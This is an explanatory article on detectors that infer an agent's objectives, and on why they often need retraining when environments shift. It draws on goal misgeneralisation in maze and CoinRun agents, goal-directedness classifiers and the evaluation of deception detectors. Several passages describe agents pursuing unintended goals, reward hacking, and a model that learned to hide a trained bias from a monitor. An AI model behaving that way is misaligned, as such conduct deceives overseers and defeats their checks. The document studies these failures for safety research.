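# Detectors of agent objectives in new environments: why they often need retraining

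## Detectors of agent objectives and what changes when the environment changes

A detector of agent objectives is a learned function that estimates what an agent is pursuing from its behaviour or from the numbers inside the neural network that controls it. Researchers use these detectors to predict what an agent will do next, to check whether training gave it the intended goal, and to catch systems pursuing a goal nobody assigned. Many detectors work well in the environment their training data came from but badly in another. Sometimes changing the detector's cut-off is enough to fix this, but sometimes the detector has to be retrained on fresh data, and much of the practical difficulty is telling which fix is needed.

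### A mouse, a maze and a piece of cheese

A mouse in a grid maze is an example of an agent in an environment. The environment consists of the states the mouse can be in (which square it occupies, where the walls and the cheese are), the actions it can take (up, down, left, right) and the rules for how actions change the state. For example, a step into a wall leaves the mouse where it was. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same construction for a language model that navigates a grid. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state, usually written as a set of probabilities. A reward function scores states or actions. In the maze of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the reward is +1 for collecting the cheese, and an optimal policy follows any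 shortest path to it.

An agent's objective, or goal, is the outcome at which its choices are directed. It can differ from the outcome the agent was rewarded for. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated mouse on randomly generated mazes in which the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they then put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and navigated competently to the corner. They call the rewarded goal the intended objective and the goal that explains the behaviour the behavioural objective. Both goals produce the same path in the training mazes, so watching the mouse there could not have shown which one it was pursuing.

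*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network from the same research, trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right five-by-five block, and found that it went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others. A detector that reports a single objective for this agent, whether the corner or the cheese, will therefore be wrong in some mazes.

### What goes in and what comes out

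*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) divides the field into behavioural and mechanistic approaches. Behavioural detectors take trajectories (sequences of states and actions) as input, while mechanistic detectors take activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes an input. The usual tool for analysing activations is a probe, which is a small, often linear classifier. Researchers have trained probes on both maze agents and chatbots.

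Behaviour depends on both an agent's goals and its abilities, which makes it hard to infer the goals from behaviour alone. Arghal and colleagues found that their agent chose the optimal action less often as the grids grew and the walls became denser, although its task stayed the same. A detector that treats bad moves as evidence of a missing goal would wrongly report that the agent lacked the goal in harder mazes. An agent with a bad goal might also behave well for as long as that helps it achieve the goal. In principle, a detector could avoid these problems by using activations instead, but it would then be tied to the internals of a particular network.

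Some detectors output the agent's goal. Inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Other detectors flag a goal as unsanctioned, meaning that the agent is pursuing something other than its assigned task. These include detectors of deception and of reward hacking, in which the agent scores well on the measured reward while defeating the purpose of the task.

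A detector can also report how goal-directed the agent is. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a formula for this, which is a calculation and not a learned detector but makes the quantity concrete. Suppose the cheese lies to the left or right of the mouse, and getting it is worth +1 and missing it −1. Model the mouse as choosing action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β · E[U | a, s]), where U is the utility and β says how sharply the mouse prefers the better option. Pick the β that predicts the real mouse best, take the average log-probability of those predictions, and subtract the log-probability that random guessing would achieve. For a mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time, this gives −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always heads for it scores 0.69. (So does a mouse that always runs away, since the measure records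 only how well the cheese explains the behaviour.)

The maximum score is the sum of the natural logarithms of the number of options at each decision. One left-or-right choice allows at most 0.69, and ten such choices allow 6.9. A cut-off chosen in a small maze is therefore a smaller fraction of the maximum score in a large one, even if the mouse hasn't changed.

### Five changes a detector can meet

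The mildest change is a new instance under the same rules, such as a maze with different walls. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of Procgen, a suite of arcade games with computer-generated levels, where the standard protocol trains an agent on 200 levels of a game and tests it on the full range. Moving the cheese out of the top right corner of a maze also keeps the rules and the reward the same, but it breaks any detector that learned to equate "walks to the top right" with "wants cheese".

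Goals can change while the rules stay fixed. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term "task generalisation" for the corresponding problem for agents, in which only the reward function differs between training and testing. If the mouse now wants water, a detector with a fixed list of goals may have no entry for water.

The environment's rules can also change, which the same work calls dynamics generalisation. For example, a mouse with the same goal makes different moves on a slippery floor. The agent's observations can change too. New colours or a new camera angle alter what the agent observes but not the maze itself.

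The agent can also change while the maze stays the same. Rajcic and Søgaard note that two systems can pursue cheese in ways that look alike from outside but have little in common internally. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two synthetic tasks, and tested whether linear and nonlinear classifiers could identify each network's task from its raw weights. Both kinds performed at chance. They conclude that networks do not directly encode goals, but the experiment seems insufficient to support this because it used weights and not activations. It does give a reason to doubt that a detector built on one network's internals will work on another's without changes.

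Finally, the agent may have a new kind of unwanted objective. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, yet it gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even when there were twice as many keys as chests. There is no particular reason to expect a detector trained to recognize corner-seeking to also recognize key-hoarding.

Several of these changes usually occur together, and the available test environments make it hard to study their effects separately. Of the 55 environments in the 2021 survey, 42 vary the starting states and 29 the observations, but only 20 vary the reward and 19 the dynamics. One varies the dynamics alone and none varies the reward alone, so the survey lists no benchmark that isolates the effect of a new goal.

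### Three shifts in the data

Statisticians describe the same problem as domain shift, which is any difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) concisely defines the main types of domain shift. Here, x is the detector's input and y is the correct label.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while P(y | x) stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and must now label cartoons. In the maze, larger grids could produce longer trajectories, but each trajectory would still indicate the same objective as before.

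A change of base rate, also known as label shift or prior probability shift, alters P(y) but not P(x | y). For example, corner-seeking mice might make up half of a training set but one in a thousand of the mice in use, while each type of mouse behaves as it did before.

In concept shift, the relation between signal and label, P(y | x), changes. For example, an agent's walk to the top right corner is evidence that it seeks cheese when the cheese is in that corner, but evidence against this when the cheese is elsewhere.

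Bayes' rule can correct for a changed base rate once the new rate is known, as *Shift Happens* (2021) describes, but concept shift is in general hard to adapt to. In extreme cases, according to *Dive into Deep Learning*, there is little alternative to collecting new labels and training from scratch. Unlabelled data may not reveal which type of shift has occurred. The textbook gives the example of every label flipping while the distribution of inputs stays the same, which would be impossible to distinguish from no change without labels. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) adds that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from a change of base rate either. Identifying the shift therefore requires knowing or assuming something about how the new environment differs from the old.

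### Ranking failure and threshold failure

Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. The detection rate is the share of positive cases that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Raising the threshold lowers both. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random positive case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

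Suppose that scores in each group follow a normal distribution, an assumption that medical statisticians call the binormal model (*Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* describes it). In an invented example, the detector was trained in environment A, where the harmless group has a mean score of 0 and the positive group has a mean of 3, both with standard deviation 1. In environment B, both groups score 1.5 higher than in A. In environment C, the harmless scores are the same as in A, but the positive group's mean falls to 0.5.

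| | Environment A | Environment B | Environment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, harmless / positive | 0 / 3 | 1.5 / 4.5 | 0 / 0.5 |
| AUROC | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.64 |
| False positives at threshold 2.33 | 1% | 20% | 1% |
| Detection at threshold 2.33 | 75% | 98% | 3% |
| Threshold that gives 1% false positives | 2.33 | 3.83 | 2.33 |
| Detection at that threshold | 75% | 75% | 3% |

In environment B, the detector has a threshold failure. It ranks cases exactly as well as before, but the old threshold now flags a fifth of the harmless ones. Moving the threshold to 3.83 restores the original performance without retraining the detector. Adjusting a threshold or the output probabilities in this way is called recalibration.

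In environment C, the detector fails at ranking. Its scores for positive and harmless cases overlap so much that no threshold works well. A threshold that catches 75% of positive cases would also flag about 57% of harmless ones. The features the detector learned mostly no longer distinguish the two groups, so it needs retraining, which means refitting some or all of its parameters on data from the new environment.

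An AUROC reported separately for each environment would not show the problem in B at all. The alarm rate would not show the problem in C if positive cases are rare, because about 1% of agents would still set off the alarm, as in A, even though the detector misses 97 out of 100 positive cases. A threshold failure can also produce few alarms. If both groups' scores had dropped by 1.5 instead of rising, false positives would have nearly vanished and detection would have fallen to 20%.

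The statistical names from the previous section do not correspond exactly to these two failures. Moving every score in the same direction can count as concept shift, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* notes, because a score of 2.5 no longer means what it did, but environment B needs only a new threshold. A changed base rate affects neither AUROC nor the two error rates, but it can still make a detector less useful in practice. In environment A, with equal numbers of harmless and positive agents, nearly 99% of alarms are genuine. With one positive agent in a thousand, only about 7% of alarms from the same detector at the same threshold are genuine.

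### Why labels are scarce

All of this assumes that someone knows which cases are positive, which is hard to know for objectives because nobody observes them directly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain the difficulty in terms of desires, beliefs and actions, where knowing two helps to predict the third. Animals' desires are fairly safe guesses (food, escape, mating), so their actions reveal their beliefs. With language models, both desires and beliefs are uncertain, and the actions fit many combinations of the two.

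Test sets therefore rely on agents whose goals researchers planted through training, specified in instructions or inferred. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse by rewarding it for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Someone labelling the mouse's goal from its training reward could not have known in advance whether the goal was colour or shape. Labels for planted deception are also uncertain. Smith and colleagues argue that a language model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably executing a reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything.

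Instructing an agent is easier. One widely used test set tells the model that it is a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it included stage directions about its posture and steady voice, which suggests that it was writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues instead told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept to that identity under questioning, and they think its belief about itself may have changed. If so, its false statement was honest. The two prompts, though similar in form, would then need different labels, neither of them "deceptive".

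Goals can also be inferred from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A plainly stated intention to deceive makes a good label. But this method labels every unstated deception as honest, so a detector that only picks up talk about deception would score very well on such data. Inferring goals from actions can also be ambiguous. Smith and colleagues discuss a model whose training rewarded it for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically in its summaries. This could be planned concealment or an acquired habit of phrasing, and the summaries alone are not enough to tell which.

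Rajcic and Søgaard go further and deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. A mouse might want cheese, this particular cheese, or an end to its hunger. Even if one rejects their general conclusion, the label for the mouse's goal depends on how finely the labeller chose to describe it, and a new environment can force the labeller to choose again, for example if there are two cheeses or the mouse has already eaten. Smith and colleagues claim, more narrowly, that we lack a set of trustworthy examples for checking whether detectors trained on simple cases generalise to strategic deception. They allow that such detectors may well do so.

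## A goal-directedness classifier tested on the Taxi game

Researchers can get around the shortage of labels by creating the agents themselves, since they then know how each one was made. Xu and Rivera (2024) tried this in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, an early attempt to detect whether a policy pursues any goal, without having to name the goal. They produced some policies by optimising for a reward and others at random, then trained a classifier to tell them apart. However, a classifier trained this way can learn to recognise how a policy was made without learning anything about goals.

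### Three ways to make a policy

A policy here is a table listing one action for each state. Uniform policy sampling (UPS) fills in the table at random. Uniform reward sampling (URS) gives every state or every move a random reward, for example between −1 and 1, and then finds a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for those rewards. Uniform sparsity sampling (USS) does the same but puts rewards on only some states or moves and leaves the rest at about zero.

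In the mouse's maze, UPS assigns an arbitrary direction to each square, so the mouse will often walk into a wall forever or pace between two squares. URS produces a mouse with likes and dislikes about every square. USS produces a mouse that cares about a few squares and may have to plan many steps ahead to reach them, which is why Xu and Rivera treat it as the most goal-directed of the three. Sparsity also serves as their stand-in for simplicity. Some such restriction is necessary because even an aimless policy is optimal for some reward function, such as one that rewards exactly the moves it makes. (This ambiguity between reward functions also causes trouble for methods that try to infer them.)

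### From a classifier to a score

The goal-directedness of a policy π is the ratio of its probability under two of these procedures. With URS and UPS, this is

G(π) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS).

Computing G directly would mean going through every possible reward function, so Xu and Rivera estimate it indirectly. Suppose a coin flip decides whether to generate a policy by URS or by UPS. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a given policy came from URS:

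P(URS | π) = 0.5 · P(π | URS) / [0.5 · P(π | URS) + 0.5 · P(π | UPS)].

The halves cancel. Write P for the left-hand side. Then 1 − P is the same fraction with P(π | UPS) on top, and dividing one by the other leaves

P / (1 − P) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS) = G(π).

A classifier trained on equal numbers of URS and UPS policies estimates P, the probability that a given policy came from URS, and G is P/(1 − P). If P = 0.9, then G = 0.9/0.1 = 9, so URS is nine times as likely as UPS to produce this policy. If P = 0.5, then G = 1 and the policy is no evidence either way. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible policies. UPS produces each of them about once in a million draws, and URS would produce one with G = 9 about nine times in a million.

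The formula holds only if half the training policies come from URS. If three quarters did, P/(1 − P) would equal 3G, and every policy would look three times as goal-directed as it should.

The same derivation works for any pair of procedures, but the meaning of G depends on the pair. Comparing URS with UPS tests whether a policy looks optimised for anything, while comparing USS with URS assumes the policy was optimised and tests whether the rewards were sparse.

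### Ten thousand random decision problems

Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 random decision problems, each with 10 states and 4 actions. Every action led to one fixed next state, and every state had a self-loop, an action that left the agent where it was. They solved half of the problems for randomly placed rewards and assigned random policies to the other half. They then trained logistic regression and a small neural network on different descriptions of each policy. One description was the raw policy with the table of transitions. Others recorded how long the policy took to enter a loop, how long the loop was, how often it chose a self-loop and how many states it kept within direct reach.

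Self-loops were the most predictive feature, followed by the number of reachable states and then the distance to a loop. Combining features added only about 0.01 to 0.04 to the accuracy, and the neural network did little better than logistic regression. Policies with more self-loops were more likely to be random, and those with more reachable states were more likely to be optimised. This makes sense because a random policy picks the guaranteed self-loop in about a quarter of states and gets stuck there. An optimised policy can usually do better by travelling to a well-rewarded region and circling within it.

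Less structured problems were harder. When Xu and Rivera drew the transition probabilities at random, generated 10,000 reward functions and solved for the optimal policy each time, the most common policy came up only one to three times. If these problems also had about a million possible policies, choosing policies uniformly at random would give much the same result, with around 48 matching pairs and usually no policy appearing three times. G would then be close to 1 for almost every policy. Retraining a classifier can't help in such an environment, because optimised and random policies have nearly the same distribution. Problems with fixed but randomly chosen transitions showed a similar, slightly weaker effect.

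The classifiers also failed to separate USS from URS, even in the structured problems. Xu and Rivera still used this comparison for much of their next experiment.

### Ordinary, planned and spoiled taxi drivers

Taxi is a small game from OpenAI's Gym, a collection of test environments. A taxi drives around a five-by-five grid, picks up a passenger at one of four stops and drops them off at another. The taxi has 25 possible positions, the passenger has five (the four stops and the taxi itself) and there are four destinations, which makes 500 states. The six actions are moving in each of four directions, picking up and dropping off. A delivery earns 20 points, an illegal pick-up or drop-off loses 10 and any other step loses 1.

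Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies with random rewards in every state (URS) and 50 with rewards in only five of the 500 states (USS). Each policy learned over 10,000 episodes, or plays of the game, by Q-learning, which builds a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each state. The policy then takes the action with the highest value. The classifiers saw only these actions, not the values, because USS values were much smaller and would have revealed the class.

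The classifiers were graph convolutional networks, which treat states as points in a graph and pass information along the connections between them. With enough training, they reached a test loss below 0.2. However, Xu and Rivera included any classifier with a loss below 0.6 in the group they used for further tests. Always answering 50% would give 0.69 on the usual cross-entropy loss, so some members of the group may have been only slightly better than guessing.

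They then tried policies from other sources. The game, its rules and its states stayed the same.

The classifiers firmly rated policies trained on Taxi's ordinary reward as URS, although a sparse rating might have been expected because most of that reward comes from a single event. Xu and Rivera also built policies with Monte Carlo tree search, a standard example of explicit planning that simulates many continuations before choosing a move. The classifiers rated these about the same as the ordinary policies, but less confidently. Xu and Rivera had expected them to look more goal-directed. Tree search wasn't entirely new to the classifiers, since half of the training data included such policies to make the classifiers less likely to simply measure how much training a policy had received.

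In another test, they switched about half of a policy's stay-put actions to moves, and the ratings went even further towards URS. Their explanation is that a taxi can earn the delivery bonus only once per episode, whereas a policy trained on random sparse rewards can find a good state and collect its reward repeatedly. Staying put or circling is therefore a sign of the USS class, and a taxi that delivers its passenger and finishes does neither. They call this explanation incomplete, but it fits the results and would be a case of concept shift, because staying put indicates a sparse goal when the goals are random states but not when the goal is to deliver a passenger.

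Finally, Xu and Rivera spoiled ordinary Taxi policies by changing 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated the spoiled policies about as goal-directed as the originals. Swapping every action with its neighbour in the game's list, which turns north into south, east into west and pick-up into drop-off, didn't change the ratings either. Xu and Rivera concluded that the classifiers were probably measuring something like how often a policy stays in the same state, and they count this as a failed test.

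Working and broken taxis get about the same scores, which is a ranking failure. There are some possible excuses, though they don't make the classifiers more useful. About 85% of each spoiled table was still intact, so a classifier that weighs all 500 states equally might change its score very little even if the taxi never arrives. A taxi with every move reversed could also be described as having a goal, that of fleeing its passengers. Xu and Rivera also had doubts about the definition behind the test, which they had borrowed from John Wentworth. It counts a policy as coherent if some assignment of long-run values to states, with no immediate payoffs, would justify its actions. When they checked how closely an ordinary Taxi agent fitted this definition, the fit got worse as the agent trained.

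The ratings also depended on how Xu and Rivera defined the sparse class. When they put rewards on 10% of states instead of 1%, all the test policies moved much closer to USS. Values of G from different versions of the classifier therefore can't be compared, even within Taxi.

### How long the reference policies must train

An earlier version of the Taxi experiment used a different sparse class, with rewards only on terminal states, where an episode ends, and trained each reference policy for 1,000 episodes. Ordinary Taxi agents looked more like this sparse class until they had trained for roughly 10,000 episodes, after which their ratings declined. Xu and Rivera tested the later classifiers on one batch of agents with a median of about 200 training episodes and another with a median of about 20,000, and the ratings stayed near zero in both.

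These results imply very different compute requirements. If ratings are reliable only for agents trained about as long as the reference policies, judging a heavily trained agent requires training every reference policy about as long as that agent. With 50 policies in each class, that takes a hundred times the compute used to train the agent, although the same classifier could then judge many agents. If ratings are reliable regardless of training length, briefly trained reference policies are enough, which is what Xu and Rivera conclude from their flat line.

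The flat line seems like weak evidence for this. Zero on the scale means URS, so the classifiers labeled every agent URS, and a classifier that only measured how often the taxi stays put could do the same. The change in the definition of the sparse class may also explain why Taxi agents looked sparse in the earlier experiment but not in the later one, since rewards at the end of an episode resemble Taxi's delivery bonus. Neither experiment varied the class definition and the training length separately.

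### Why the classifier cannot leave Taxi

The Taxi classifiers take as input a policy for 500 states and six actions. Each entry stands for a particular arrangement of taxi, passenger and destination. A game with 300 states would leave entries blank, and one with 1,000 would not fit. Entry 137 and action 4 would mean something else in another game, even one with exactly 500 states and six actions. A graph network can in principle accept graphs of different sizes because it applies the same weights at every node, but the action numbers would still have different meanings in different games.

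The classifier therefore can't be recalibrated for a new game, which needs new reference policies and a new classifier. The features from the random decision problems transfer more easily, since a self-loop is defined the same way in any environment with discrete states. This let one classifier cover thousands of different problems, though all of them came from the same generator.

The method has a deeper problem with CartPole, another Gym game, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. A state in CartPole consists of four continuous numbers (the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and rotation speed of the pole), so an agent almost never reaches exactly the same state twice. Trying to assign sparse rewards to individual states therefore gave each state the agent reached a new random reward, just as URS would. This made the two classes indistinguishable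 to any classifier.

One remedy is to divide the continuous space into cells and treat each as a state, but Xu and Rivera warn that this can be computationally infeasible. Dividing each of CartPole's four numbers into just 20 intervals would give 160,000 cells, 320 times the number of states in Taxi.

### From taxis to language models

For language models, Xu and Rivera trained their classifier on activations, as one would train a probe, instead of on policy tables. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As a loose analogy to sparse rewards, they computed the training loss on only one or ten random tokens (words or pieces of words) in a sequence, while the dense version used every token.

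Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to distinguish the one-token models from the dense models by their activations, then tested it on models fine-tuned on different problems, from the Orca-Math dataset. It rated the one-token models sparsest and the dense models least sparse, with the ten-token models in between, although its training data included no ten-token models. A classifier trained on ten-token and dense models also ordered the three groups correctly. Accuracy for the dense loss exceeded 70%. In a more tentative test, the one-token classifier labelled a model trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, as sparse about 66% of the time.

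This is a better result than in Taxi, but the change of environment was milder. Both datasets contain school-level mathematics problems, and the underlying model and fine-tuning method stayed the same. Xu and Rivera caution that they have not shown that the classifier generalises between types of model, and that it may be overfitting to their fine-tuning process. For example, a loss on one token gives the model much less to learn from than a loss on all of them, so the classifier might be detecting how much fine-tuning changed the model. They recommend training the classifier on models with more varied datasets and settings. Even then, the experiment would still assume that a model trained on a sparse loss is more goal-directed, which has to be shown separately.

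### Measures without a trained classifier

Xu and Rivera's ratio has a close relative in Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. They compare two explanations of a trajectory. A "device" reacts to its inputs by fixed rules, with some random error, while an "agent" usually takes the best action for some goal. With equal prior probabilities, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | trajectory) = P(trajectory | agent) / [P(trajectory | agent) + P(trajectory | device)].

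Orseau and colleagues' formula has the same form as the one for P(URS | π), but they calculate both likelihoods from explicit models instead of training a classifier. In their grid world, a device's next move depends only on its last move and what is directly in front of it. An agent's goal is to reach one of four coloured balloons. The calculation averages over many possible devices and the four goals, so the observer does not need to know which rule or goal is correct.

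The classifier labeled a system that ran in circles for 25 steps as a device, with near certainty. It labeled a system that went straight to the magenta balloon as an agent, with odds of about 940 to 1. A system that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still classified as an agent. Random movement was hard to explain as either an agent or a device, and the classifier gave it a 92% probability of being a device.

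The classification can depend on which explanations the observer allows. In one trajectory, the system headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device explanation fitted better if agents could not change goals, but the agent explanation fitted much better when Orseau and colleagues allowed occasional changes. They therefore describe the probability as subjective. A system heading for a fifth object in the grid could also be mistaken for a device, since none of the four listed goals would explain its route.

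Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the measure from MacDermott and colleagues that gave the cheese-seeking mouse its score of 0.19. Its baseline is random guessing, whereas Orseau and colleagues use reactive rules. A mouse that circles predictably could therefore score well on MEG if some goal predicted the circling, even if a simple rule predicted it better. If the goal is unknown, MEG can be calculated by searching for the utility function that best predicts the behaviour. In practice, a neural network represents the candidate functions, and the search may miss the best one, so the result is only a lower bound on MEG.

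MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which the agent has to reach a goal square without letting the wind blow it off a cliff. MEG fell towards zero as they made the agent's actions more random. MEG for the known goal also fell when they kept the agent optimal but extended the goal region from one square to four, because success was then weaker evidence of deliberate effort. MEG for an unknown goal stayed high, since the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal explained this well. An optimal agent's score for a known goal can therefore drop because the environment has become easier.

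| | Xu and Rivera | Orseau and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Odds that a policy came from one sampling procedure and not another | Probability that a system is an agent | How much better than chance a goal predicts the actions |
| Rival explanation | Random policy, or denser rewards | Reactive rules | Random choice |
| Needed in a new environment | New reference policies and usually a new classifier | A list of goals and the best actions for each | The ability to run policies there |

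Neither of the calculated measures needs retraining, but both have to be recomputed in each environment. Computing MEG requires running different policies in the environment, so recorded behaviour alone is not enough. The score also depends on where the agent spends its time. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores if a different first step takes them into different regions. They suggest that a true goal might be one that keeps predicting behaviour after the distribution shifts, but leave this to future work.

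### Is there anything to detect?

Rajcic and Søgaard criticise both MEG and Xu and Rivera's classifier, and some of their examples involve changes to the environment. If someone removes the cheese from the maze, the mouse may want cheese as much as before, but pursuing it becomes indistinguishable from wandering about. MEG is zero by definition when the agent can't affect the outcome, so, as Rajcic and Søgaard note, every possible behaviour then scores zero.

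Adding a second mouse causes a different problem. If the mice compete, a mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese has to work out whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's reasoning, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A measure that treats the rest of the world as passive avoids these calculations, but may predict behaviour badly when other agents affect the outcome.

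One objection to detectors that use activations is that a goal may lie partly outside the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that finds cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese at all. Its activations would show a search for yellow things, which is a search for cheese only because of what the maze contains. If the maze contained a lemon, the mouse could have the same activations and end up at the lemon.

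The usual reply is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's instrumentalist view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does. Orseau and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues, and Xu and Rivera all start from this idea, so none of them has to assume that a goal is an object inside the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that the measurement then describes the fit between a system and an observer's model of it, so it isn't objective. But they are open to using such measures as heuristics if researchers state their assumptions and stick to suitable settings. The two sides now seem to disagree mostly about the word "objective".

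Under the instrumentalist reply, attributing goals to an agent must also help predict its behaviour in each new environment. The Taxi classifiers gave similar ratings to taxis that deliver passengers and taxis stuck in loops. Their ratings did not predict even this basic difference, so we can reject the classifiers without deciding what a goal really is.

### Evaluations since 2024

Rajcic and Søgaard prefer observing agents in realistic simulations to probing for goals, though they accept that simulations can become outdated as people find new uses for agents. Later evaluations of language-model agents have also focused on behaviour in context. *Just Do It!?* (2025) studies "blind goal-directedness" in agents that operate a computer, where an agent continues with a task even when it is unsafe or makes no sense. A language model judges each run from a description of the pattern, the task,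 an explanation specific to that task and a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. It judges separately whether the agent showed the unwanted intention and whether the agent carried it out. A new task needs a new explanation instead of a new classifier, but someone has to know in advance what failure would look like.

Arghal and colleagues use simpler measures to assess how their language model navigates a grid. Goal success rate is the share of attempts that end at the goal. Accuracy is the share of actions that an optimal policy could have taken, averaged over attempts. An agent that makes eight optimal moves out of ten and then runs out of time scores 0.8 for accuracy on that attempt and 0 for success. Both measures are easy to compute in any grid of this kind, but computing them requires assuming what the goal is, so they cannot be used to discover an unexpected one.

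*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a graded alternative, the Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari derived from American case law and philosophical writing on intent. On its scale for purpose, a purely reactive system scores 0, one that keeps its goal despite distractions or moderate disturbances scores 3, and one whose policies persist and generalise across contexts scores 4. An evaluator who has seen the agent in only one environment would lack the evidence to give it a 4.

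## Reward functions inferred in one environment and used in another

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer what an agent's goal is, rather than how goal-directed it is, by searching for a reward function that the agent's behaviour would maximise. An observer with the right reward function could predict the agent's behaviour in a new environment by working out the best actions under the new rules. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, compare this to a problem in economics. Patterns in people's past decisions can break down when a government changes its policies, so an economist needs to know what people want as well as what they did.

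A common version of IRL assumes that trajectories with higher reward are exponentially more likely, and adjusts the reward function to make the observed trajectories as likely as possible. But many reward functions usually fit equally well. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal and that rescaling a reward changes no decision. More seriously, the same behaviour can be optimal under two rewards that call for different actions in another environment.

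### A coin in a corridor

Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of cells numbered 0 to 10, with a coin in cell 10. An observer wants to know whether the agent's objective is to get the coin or to reach the right end. The agent takes the step that serves its objective with probability 0.9 and the opposite step with probability 0.1. Moving right serves both objectives in every cell, so each step has the same probability under either objective, and the observer's odds between them never change, however many episodes the observer watches.

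The coin is now in cell 3, and the agent starts in cell 5. If the agent walks five steps right, each step has probability 0.9 under "reach the right end" but 0.1 under "get the coin". Each step therefore favours the right end by 9 to 1, and five steps favour it by 9⁵ (59,049) to 1.

Moving the coin doesn't always help. With the coin in cell 8 and the agent in cell 5, both objectives favour the same three steps, so if reaching the coin ends the episode, the observer learns nothing about which objective the agent has. The calculation also compares only the objectives on the observer's list, as do the goal recognisers in the next section. For example, it leaves out "keep moving right", which would explain the five steps as well as "reach the right end" does.

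### What the CoinRun agents learned

CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, is a more complicated version of this corridor. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

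They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent earns little reward in a new environment but still acts competently towards some other goal. Their formal definition requires that the behaviour look more like an agent's than a device's, in the sense of Orseau and colleagues. The coin may still have influenced the agents somewhat, because they missed it less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have.

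Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. The mouse's maze required more variation. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese randomly within a region in the upper right corner and made the region larger, but the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, possibly because when the cheese is a few squares from the corner, the routes to the cheese and the corner are nearly the same, so most of the mouse's steps don't distinguish between the goals.

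Moving the coin showed that the CoinRun agent was not simply pursuing the coin, but it could have been trying to reach the end wall or just to move right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time.

The network had a second output, called the critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the part that chooses actions. Its estimates were highest when the agent was beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. A detector based on the critic would therefore report that the agent's objective is to reach the wall, while one based on behaviour would report that its objective is to go right. This difference would only show up in a level with a permeable wall.

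### Goals compatible with training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) define the training-compatible goal set, the set of goals that training does not rule out. It contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward in each state it visited during training. For CoinRun, it includes functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level.

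This set can be very large. If the coin can be placed in any of the corridor's 11 cells, there are 121 states, one for each combination of the agent's cell and the coin's. Training with the coin in cell 10 covers at most 11 of them. The coin doesn't move during an episode, so the agent can't reach the other 110 states from these, and the rewards there could have any values without changing the best action in training.

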